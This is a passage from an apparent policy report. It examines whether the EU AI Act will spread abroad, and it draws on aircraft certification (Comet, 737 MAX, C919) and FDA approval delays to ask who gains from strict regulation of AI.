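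Commentators often use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, as Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act*. Some EU laws apply to companies abroad. An American developer whose chatbot has European users must obey the AI Act for those users, wherever its offices are. The law spreads de facto if the developer also follows it for customers in Japan, where it doesn't have to, and de jure if Japan passes a similar law. EU rules can also enter treaties and technical standards that other countries then adopt. A company that obeys EU law only in Europe is not an example of the Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, although reports on the AI Act's influence often count it as one.

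### When do companies follow EU rules everywhere?

Bradford's theory has five conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others. One is that the jurisdiction's market must be too valuable for companies to abandon, which depends on how much each company sells there. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted to it. AI developers are similarly split. Nagrath reports that over 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2% rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, both Chinese. American developers therefore have a strong reason to comply with the AI Act, while Chinese developers have hardly any.

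The jurisdiction also needs the capacity to write and enforce rules. The EU had little such capacity when its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of new models had to publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission could not enforce this duty until 2026. Some developers published only a paragraph or two, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*.

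A jurisdiction's rules must be stricter than those elsewhere to set the standard for others, so that a company that meets them also meets everyone else's. Almada (2025) doubts that the EU's AI rules will always be stricter in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other governments could protect them more strictly than the AI Act does.

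The people or things a jurisdiction regulates must also be unable to leave it. Investors can shift their trading out of Europe to avoid a tax, but European consumers stay where they are. The AI Act meets this condition well because it covers any developer whose system has users in the EU.

Finally, making different versions for different markets must be expensive. Dow Chemical announced that everything it produced would comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it was sold. But film distributors could easily divide the world into regions by putting codes on DVDs. Bradford thought internet services were more like chemicals, because Google had trouble separating its European data from the rest. She warned, though, that new technology might make this easier.

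A company deciding whether to sell its European version everywhere has to compare the earnings it would lose outside Europe with the cost of maintaining a second version. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second version would cost €5 million a year to maintain and that the company earns €1 billion a year outside Europe. The company will sell one version worldwide if doing so would reduce those earnings by 0.2%, or €2 million, but will make two if it would reduce them by 1%, or €10 million. The cost of maintaining a second version grows little with sales, so the largest companies have the strongest reason to make two.

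*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views of how this comparison works out for AI. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and give the documents required by the Act only to Europeans. Training is the main expense, so keeping two levels of paperwork adds little cost. Iradukunda disagrees, pointing to the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer could avoid them elsewhere only by making a different model for each market.

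Each view fits some of the Act's duties. A developer that has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons has little reason to train a second model without that safeguard. But it can easily send a risk assessment only to EU regulators. It can also release the model in America months before Europe, which loses it some European sales but doesn't require a second model.

### How far did the GDPR spread?

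The GDPR is the best-known digital example of the Brussels effect. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) notes that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and that it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil. Governments had a practical reason to copy it, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate. Regulators also enforced the law, and by March 2026 they had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, just for using data without a proper legal basis.

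Even so, companies did not extend all of its protection to the rest of the world. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries, including Germany and Spain. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten. The sites also connected to 50.5% fewer trackers when the visitor was in the EU, which would not have happened if they had followed EU rules everywhere. Yu and colleagues conclude that the law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" for Europeans. (They measured tracking before visitors clicked on anything, so Europeans who accept cookies get less protection than this.)

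A law can also resemble the GDPR without having the same effect. California lets websites track visitors until they object, while the EU requires consent first. Of the ten places in the study, California and Australia had the most tracking.

The GDPR has had more influence on AI companies' privacy policies than the AI Act has. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* found that chatbot makers use the GDPR's terms, while only Mistral, a French company, explicitly refers to the AI Act.

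 That 2025 study came out before most of the Act's duties applied, however, so later policies may mention it more.

### What did forecasters expect of the AI Act?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed forecast of the EU AI Act's influence abroad, when the Act was still a draft. They expected companies to follow parts of it worldwide, especially for medical devices, software that manages workers, and some legal technology. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, because those markets are more regional.

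They mostly considered when a developer would have to split a product. Duties on accuracy or cybersecurity can affect a product's basic design, so a developer avoiding them outside Europe would have to maintain two versions from an early stage. A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can easily be limited to European users. Compliance costs could still give developers a reason to keep a separate version for Europe. The Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

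Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States. But they saw little chance that the EU could reward countries for copying it, as it does with the GDPR, because the draft had no similar provision for laws the EU considers equivalent. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year, predicted only a limited Brussels effect, a forecast that so far looks more accurate.

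### How many companies outside Europe follow the Act?

The best data on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. It studied 2,973 companies worldwide, as Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. The last figure made the headlines, but it describes a small group:

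2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

That is about 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of the group, or roughly 34 companies.

Hajdari first says that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems reach Europeans. Many of the 96 may therefore cite it because they have to obey it. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sample is European. If four in five of the companies were based elsewhere, European companies would be citing the Act more than four times as often as the others.

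Citing a law is also easier than following it. The researchers relied on public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Only 12.4% of the companies required a human to review individual AI decisions. But a company can adopt the Act's methods without naming it, so the count could miss some of the Act's influence.

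The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* treats the same data as a sign of revival. It also acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by making Europe-only versions of their products. Others delayed their European releases. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Neither delay was due to the AI Act, but both show that large companies can treat Europe separately when they want to.

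### Few governments have copied it

In 2025, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington found few laws modeled on the EU's AI Act. Peru had passed two similar laws, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil had drafted others, but Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament, and industry pressure had weakened parts of Brazil's. South Korea's law borrows some of the Act's language but requires no outside audit and caps fines at about €21,000. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it already adopts most EU market rules under a trade agreement.

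Schwab and colleagues examined individual provisions in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. By July 2026, 16 of them had addressed at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. Other governments have therefore addressed many of the same topics as the EU without imposing the costliest duties, and they may have taken those topics from international agreements instead of EU law.

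The sample leaves out the United States, where California passed a law on the most capable models in 2025. The law builds partly on safety frameworks that developers had already published, and its main categories of harm have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. Its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is ten times the EU's.

CEPA suggests that the Act's complexity and up-front costs deter other governments. Poorer countries may have particular trouble with it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that European rules don't suit their economies or their capacity to enforce them.

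American pressure can also discourage other countries from copying a jurisdiction's rules, and weaken copies that already exist. Britain, Japan and South Korea had seemed to be following the example of the EU's Digital Markets Act. In a 2026 update, CEPA found that they had narrowed their rules or stepped back from enforcing them, as the US government put pressure on governments it thought discriminated against American technology companies. A jurisdiction's influence over other countries' laws can therefore fade within a few years.

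Crum argues that when nobody knows which AI rules work, governments try different ones, watch each other, and copy selectively. This account fits the record better than the idea that one jurisdiction sets the rules for everyone. The process also favours followers, who can learn from Europe's mistakes without bearing the consequences.

### Who writes the technical standards?

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards for the details. Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for companies or consultancies. American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries, so a European committee doesn't necessarily favour European firms.

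In 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and by late 2025 was aiming for the end of 2026. This delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, were faster, publishing a standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, before the AI Act became law. An American standards body runs the secretariat of the committee that wrote it. Companies can already get certified to the standard, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that certification doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. Only the European standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, once the EU has adopted them. A company selling in Europe may therefore need to meet both the international and European standards.

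Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to influence ISO's work on AI, as it had with product safety. But an international committee can adopt a European method only after somebody has written it down. Denmark's approval scheme for wind turbines influenced later standards after engineers had used it on real machines for years. The EU passed its AI Act before it had comparable methods, so acting early gave it less influence than it might have had. The OECD also influenced the EU, since the Act's definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's.

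The European standards could still spread if they prove useful. A company that has learned to meet them would save money if ISO adopted similar ones, so it would have a reason to argue for that.

### Whose companies benefit?

Once European companies have paid to comply with EU rules, they want those rules to spread so that foreign competitors bear the same cost. The EU cited its airlines' competitiveness when it decided to make foreign airlines buy emission permits for flights to and from Europe. After protests from the United States, China and others, it exempted most long-haul flights.

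Having similar rules abroad helps a jurisdiction most when it has many exporters, and Europe has few in AI. Nagrath cites a count of 40 American and only three European foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. If more countries copied the AI Act, the main result would be American developers competing with each other under similar rules in more places. European developers would gain some protection from less careful rivals, but small ones would also have to show that they comply in each new country.

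Large foreign companies are often better placed to benefit. They may want their own governments to copy EU rules, because the rules would burden their smaller domestic rivals more. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some big technology companies called for an American privacy law after the GDPR passed. But they found only one EU regulation, on environmental management, that had clearly spread through this kind of lobbying.

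Something similar happened with EU competition law. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, rejects the charge that the EU uses it to protect European firms, because the main winners from its cases against American companies were usually other American companies. This is good evidence against protectionism, but it also means that Europe can set rules for a market without its own companies gaining much market share.

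Crum cites Bradford's more hopeful suggestion that Europe could gain commercially if consumers prefer AI that meets high standards. This would help European developers only if foreign ones couldn't meet the same standards. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data, companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than European companies on basics such as board oversight and having a clear AI plan. These foreign companies are probably unusually well prepared, but they are also the ones European developers have to compete with.

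European testing and certification companies may have better prospects. Several already certify machinery and medical devices for manufacturers around the world. They would gain customers wherever governments or buyers accepted European AI standards, even if all the developers were American.

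## Who gained from strict aircraft certification?

Airlines and passengers cannot inspect a wing for hidden cracks, so official approval matters more in aviation than in most industries. American law has required certificates for civil aircraft since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. This record is long enough to see which manufacturers gained from strict rules and how long they kept the gains.

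### How an airliner gets its certificate

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design as safe to build and fly. The American authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its European counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA's *How it Works* describes the opening phases of a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the planned aircraft and applies for approval of both the design and the factory. The FAA appoints a project manager and starts to assess the risks.
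2. They settle which rules the design has to meet. If it has a feature that no existing rule covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
3. They agree how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each rule, for example by calculation or by a test.
4. The manufacturer does the tests. Engineers load a wing to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service, and a cabin full of volunteers has to get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.
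5. The FAA issues the type certificate. Each finished aircraft still needs its own certificate, and if a fault appears later, the FAA can order every American operator to repair it or stop flying.

A new aircraft type takes between five and nine years to certify, and a changed version of an existing one usually takes three to five, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. Certification costs hundreds of millions of dollars for an airliner and about $25 million for a small general aviation aircraft, according to doc.surf's *Type certificate*. For a new airliner, that is a small part of the total development cost, which can exceed $10 billion. But delays are expensive, because the manufacturer has to keep paying its engineers before it can sell the aircraft.

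Aviation authorities accept a standard called DO-178C, which sorts aircraft software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. It sets objectives for each level and leaves the programming methods to the developer.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
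| C | Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires more independent checking and more thorough tests. Suppose the software may reverse the engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, one test with both conditions met can be enough, because it runs that line of code. At level A, the developer must also show that the thrust stays forward when either condition is missing, which takes three tests in total.

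### The Comet's lessons went to its rivals

The British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

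Government investigators then put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because repeated stretching had cracked the metal near a window. De Havilland had put part of a cabin through 18,000 such cycles without trouble, but it had first tested that part at a much higher pressure, which had probably strengthened it by accident.

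A public inquiry published these findings, so Boeing and Douglas could learn about metal fatigue in pressurised jets without losing an aircraft. De Havilland's chief test pilot recalled that people at American manufacturers had privately admitted the same thing would otherwise have happened to them. An improved Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the 707, but the 707 was much larger. De Havilland built 114 Comets, while Douglas built 556 DC-8s and Boeing built more than 800 of its 707s.

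This is a clear example of a spillover, but it is weaker evidence about strict rules, because de Havilland was early to adopt a technology, not a safety obligation. Boeing also had other advantages, including an air force order for a tanker based on the same prototype. That prototype first flew in July 1954, before the inquiry began its hearings. A stricter British authority might have helped de Havilland. If it had required a fatigue test on a complete, untouched cabin in 1951, the Comet would have entered service later but might have kept some of its lead.

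Lockheed had a similar experience with its Electra, a propeller airliner whose wings broke off in two crashes in 1959 and 1960. Lockheed spent $2.5 million to find the cause, a vibration that spread from the engines to the wings, and $25 million to fix the aircraft. Designers of later propeller aircraft could check for the same vibration for far less.

### What is a trusted certifier worth?

A certificate doesn't automatically count abroad, so a manufacturer that wants to export has to ask foreign authorities to validate it. Authorities that trust each other save time by relying on most of each other's tests. In August 2026 the Brazilian company Embraer announced that Brazil, the United States and the EU had all certified its Phenom 300EV business jet, little more than a month after its unveiling, according to Drab (2026), in *Le Phenom 300EV d’Embraer est certifié par l’ANAC, la FAA et l’EASA*.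 (It is an update of an existing jet, which is much easier to certify than a new airliner.)

China's C919 has been much slower to gain acceptance abroad. The state-owned manufacturer COMAC designed it to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. China's aviation regulator certified it in 2022, and it entered service there the next year. COMAC hoped for European approval in 2025, but in April of that year EASA's director said approval would take another three to six years, Business Recorder (2025) reported.

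By July 2026 European pilots had nearly finished test-flying the C919 in Shanghai, part of the third of EASA's four steps. Sources quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) said the pilots had found "no major hardware risks", but did not expect a certificate soon. EASA had still not approved the jet in late November, when *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) described Western approval as "a multi-year process".

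China already has aviation safety agreements with Europe and the United States (Fortune, 2024). Such agreements let authorities rely on each other's work but don't require them to.

The C919's lack of EASA certification limits COMAC's market. Most countries require their airlines to fly aircraft types that a major regulator such as EASA or the FAA has approved, and Business Recorder reported that foreign airlines and leasing companies wanted EASA's approval before they would consider the C919. An executive at the parent company of Malaysia Airlines made a similar point in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026). COMAC delivered 37 C919s in the aircraft's first three years of service, all to Chinese airlines, while Airbus delivered 81 aircraft in May 2026 alone. Certification explains only part of that gap, because COMAC also builds slowly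 and depends on Western engines.

COMAC has partly avoided the problem with a smaller jet, the C909. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine of them, and that Air Cambodia agreed in July 2026 to buy 20. But COMAC has to persuade each country's aviation authority separately. Indonesia, for example, asked for evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights. All these authorities could rely on a certificate from EASA.

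China may also have put pressure on EASA to approve the C919. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026), that China appeared to have held up new Airbus aircraft for this purpose. The delay affected about 20 aircraft. Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2026) counted 16 Airbus deliveries to Chinese airlines from January to May, down from 47 a year earlier. EASA's reputation therefore protects Airbus from a competitor but also exposes Airbus to retaliation for decisions the company doesn't control.

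Manufacturers outside Europe, such as Embraer, can benefit from EASA's reputation, and Airbus once benefited from America's. The FAA approved the first Airbus airliner, the A300, in 1974, within months of the European authorities, which allowed Airbus to sell the aircraft to American airlines. The United States had gained great influence over aviation standards by starting early, and Airbus used the resulting certificate to become Boeing's main rival.

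### What did weaker oversight cost Boeing?

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the design better than officials do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI developers, reports that this delegation grew until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the 737 MAX's parts.

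Boeing applied for the 737 MAX's certificate in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. The FAA treated the aircraft as a new version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. The FAA described the design changes as "minor" on one web page and "major" on another.

One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. It also let MCAS act on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Grading failures by the harm they could cause protects passengers only if the grader predicts that harm correctly.

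Authorities around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA lifted its ban after 20 months, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost at $18.6 billion, mostly for compensating airlines and for slower, more expensive production. A year later the company agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement of a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the plane's MCAS flight-control software.

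Suppose, with an invented figure, that a more thorough review of MCAS would have cost Boeing another $500 million in work and delay. Boeing would have come out ahead if the review had cut the risk of disaster by more than

500 / 18,600 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

Even without counting the passengers' lives, the review seems inexpensive in hindsight, but a manager who weighed the costs rationally in 2012 and put the risk below 1% would have turned it down. Strict oversight can therefore help a company that would not have chosen it.

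The effect on Boeing's market share was large at first. An estimate quoted by Fortune (2015) put Boeing and Airbus at "about 50-50" in 2015. The table shows their later deliveries. The 2025 figures come from ARY News' *Boeing deliveries fall 17% in November, trail Airbus* and Forecast International's *Airbus and Boeing Report November 2025 Commercial Aircraft Orders and Deliveries* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026).

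| Period | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| January–November 2025 | 537 | 657 | 45% |
| January–October 2026 | 524 | 621 | 46% |

Boeing has recovered most of its market share, and in October 2026 it had its best October for net orders since 1997. Airlines had few alternatives to Boeing, because Airbus had sold its production years ahead and no other company makes comparable aircraft in large numbers. Boeing lost more than $35 billion between 2019 and 2024, but the pandemic, a strike and losses on military contracts account for much of that.

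Newer versions of the 737 MAX have had to wait for certification. *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the MAX 7, the smallest version, only in August 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, and required changes to its flight-control software and cockpit alerts. The MAX 10, the largest, followed in October after a five-year wait, and its first customer will receive it in 2027, according to *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026).

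The FAA lost trust as well. China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and EASA did its own review before letting the aircraft fly in Europe again. A 2020 law limited self-certification of critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection. It is unclear how much weak oversight contributed to the disaster, because Boeing had withheld information that a larger FAA team might also have missed.

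### Did safer flying bring every airline more passengers?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how likely a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world was to die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
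| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by half or more in most decades. On American airlines it is now below 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Certification explains only part of the decline. Engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and staff could report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, which let analysts spot problems before they caused crashes.

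Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Cheaper tickets and higher incomes explain most of that growth, but many people would presumably not have flown if flying were still as dangerous as in 1970. Evidence from individual crashes is mixed. In 1988 the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found only weak signs that passengers avoided an airline after an accident. In 1998 Bosch, Eckard and Singal concluded from share prices that passengers both switch to rival airlines and fly less after a crash.

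If a crash makes people fly less, each airline benefits when the others are safe. This may be why aviation companies avoid competing on safety. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) mentions an Airbus advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Many airlines objected, presumably including some that flew both makes, and Airbus withdrew the advertisement.

A safer industry benefits all its members, much as a common standard raises every firm's profit in the models. But an airline gets this benefit whether or not it adopted a safety measure early, so the benefit isn't a competitive advantage.

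### Few newcomers and old designs

Manufacturers that already know how to get an aircraft certified have a lasting advantage. Mitsubishi, one of Japan's largest engineering companies, launched a regional jet program in 2008 and planned to deliver the first plane in 2013. It gave up in 2023 without a certificate, after spending roughly a trillion yen (over $7 billion). The company admitted that it had not understood at first how complex certification was. It had access to all the rules, but no staff who had recently taken an airliner through certification.

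Certifying an airliner doesn't guarantee commercial success. The Canadian company Bombardier certified its new CSeries jet in 2015, more than two years late, and then ran so short of money that it handed control of the programme to Airbus for one dollar. The cost of designing and producing an airliner would keep most companies out even if certification were free. So certification strengthens the position of Boeing and Airbus but did not create it. Airlines pay higher prices because the two companies face so little competition.

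Strict approval also slows new designs. Boeing launched the 777X in 2013 and planned to deliver it in 2020, but its timetable was still uncertain in September 2026, according to Guillot's *L'EDITO. Le calendrier du 777X se tend encore davantage pour Boeing* (2026).

A new aircraft type takes longer to certify than a modified one, so manufacturers have a reason to keep modifying old designs. Boeing responded to Airbus's updated A320 with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on a 1960s airframe. It added the MCAS software because those engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Strict rules for new aircraft gave Boeing a reason to present the MAX as similar to earlier 737s.

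### How much of this applies to AI?

In 2020, Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people in aviation about the industry's adoption of AI. According to Gupta's summary, he found a gentle "race to the top" on safety and little sign that competition would undermine it. Hunt thought that companies that paid early for testing would gain an advantage once they could use AI in critical systems. At the time, though, the industry used AI mostly for jobs such as planning routes and predicting repairs, partly because certification was slow. Hunt studied AI under aviation's rules, so his findings are weak evidence about developers that don't face those rules.

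Five years later the standards were still at an early stage. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) calls EASA a first mover because it set up an AI task force in 2018, but adds that traditional certification can't deal with software as opaque and unpredictable as AI. An engineer can list the conditions in an ordinary program, like the one in the thrust example, and test each one. A neural network has very few such conditions in its code because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned from data, so a developer could run every line and still have tested almost none of that behaviour.

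*Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless proposes an approval process for the most capable AI models based mainly on the FAA's type certificate. Whether developers would gain from such strictness depends on conditions that made it pay in aviation:

| Condition | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Everyone hears about a crash | Partly: some failures are public, but others are scattered or known only to the developer |
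| Public investigations | Independent experts find and publish the cause | Rarely: developers mostly investigate themselves |
| Mutual recognition | Major authorities rely on each other's tests | Not yet: no certificate for AI models has similar standing |
| Buyers who demand certification | Airlines and leasing companies insist on it | In a few fields, such as medical devices |

AI failures are harder to see than aircraft failures partly because there is no agreed definition of an AI failure. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Mykel Kochenderfer explains that safety in aviation is physical, while in AI it depends on the application. A collision between two aircraft is obviously a failure, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice was one, and the patient may never find out that it was wrong.

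Governments could do more about investigations. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation works because airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them. The paper also supports a proposal to keep incident reports separate from liability, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes from the MAX that whoever checks an AI developer must be genuinely independent of it. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the companies themselves, or evaluators under contract to them, now do most of the checking. That paper draws on aviation software and other fields for better ways to document safety.

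Public investigations would make AI safer, but they would also give a careful developer's lessons to its rivals for free, as happened with the Comet. The developer would instead gain sales from recognised certificates and buyers who insist on them, but AI mostly lacks both. Buyers are unlikely to insist on a certificate unless the law requires one or they trust whoever issues it, and the FAA and EASA earned that trust over decades.

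Approval delays could also matter more for AI models than for aircraft. An airliner can sell for thirty years, so a seven-year approval process takes less than a quarter as long as its time on the market. If developers replace a model after one year, even a six-month process takes half as long as the model's time on the market. A regulator could approve a family of models once and review only the changes, as the FAA does with new versions of an aircraft. It would then have to decide which changes are minor, and the developer would have the same reason as Boeing to call most of them minor.

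## Do the first firms through drug and device approval gain or lose?

Too few companies build airliners to measure the burden on the first one to go through a new kind of approval. Medicine offers far more cases, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed thousands of products and keeps a record of how long each approval took. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, used these records to compare the first medical device of each kind with later ones.

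### A seven-month wait

The study covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007 and eventually won approval. The FDA sorts such devices into narrow product codes, and the sample spans 249 of them. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first. After allowing for the year, the medical specialty, the company's experience with the FDA and any fast-track review, the first device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same figures.

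Only the first applicant faced this delay. The FDA took no longer to approve the second device in a code than later ones, even though some makers had applied while it was still reviewing the first.

Stern estimates that tying up capital for 7.2 months costs at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the $94 million average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A second estimate, that the delay costs 8% of a device's lifetime revenue, is less reliable because it uses figures from one company, Medtronic, and assumes that sales missed during the delay are never recovered.

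The pioneer may still gain overall, since its device was the only approved one of its kind for an average of 3.8 years. Stern measured the cost of going first but did not measure whether pioneers profited overall.

### What the regulator learns

The obvious explanation for the delay is that new technology is hard to understand. Stern tested this on heart devices. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some newer designs their own product codes, and the first device in each new code still waited longer, although the FDA had known the technology for over a decade. Across eight families of heart devices, being first in a code added between five and seven months, while being first in the whole family made no measurable difference. (With only eight families, that second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large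 effect.)

Stern's explanation is that nobody had settled what the application should contain. Drug trials follow standard phases, but a device trial can take many forms, and the first applicant has to find out which evidence will satisfy the FDA. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Once the FDA knows what it wants, later applicants can plan their trials accordingly without paying to find out.

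The FDA asks panels of outside experts to vote on new products, and some of these experts have financial ties to companies. Stern found that experts with such ties were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, mainly because they supported products that competed with those companies' own. They may expect a rival's approval to make the next device easier to approve. But companies may also hire experts who are enthusiastic about that type of treatment.

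The FDA sometimes publishes what it has learned. In 2008 it issued guidance on drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine. By then it had been receiving applications for six years and had approved four of these stents. Stern studied this and three similar documents on heart devices. Approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41%, relative to similar devices that had no guidance.

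That figure is probably too high. Only 15 of the applications came after guidance, all of them in 2008 or later, so some slow ones may still have been under review and missing from the data. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 to avoid this bias. More guidance isn't always better. In *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation*, Daizadeh (2022) found that guidance documents and product approvals rose together until about 2015, when the relationship reversed. Daizadeh, who works for the drug company Takeda, calls this evidence preliminary.

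The regulator can also ask for less once it understands a type of product, which helps the companies that come later. Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that easing the approval of established device types led to more and better inventions, especially from small companies, without an increase in severe injuries or deaths.

Going first seems to deter companies with little money. Small independent companies made up between 7% and 17% of pioneers in heart devices, depending on the definition, and between 14% and 23% of followers. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance. In drugs, though, small companies made up between 36% and 55% of pioneers, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

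Drug pioneers don't face the same delay. In Stern's data on 693 drugs, each successive drug for a disease took about 2% longer to approve, so the first had a slight advantage. Its maker knows what to submit, and the FDA is under pressure from patients who have no other treatment. Being first is therefore a handicap mainly where the regulator hasn't yet worked out how to judge the product.

### Why British drug companies outgrew French ones

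The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas argued in 1994 that policies that demand more of companies can strengthen a country's industry. In his account, Britain made its drug companies meet high standards and compete with foreign ones, and a few of them came to sell drugs worldwide. French officials kept prices low and sheltered local firms, which relied on selling small variations on existing drugs that few foreign doctors wanted.

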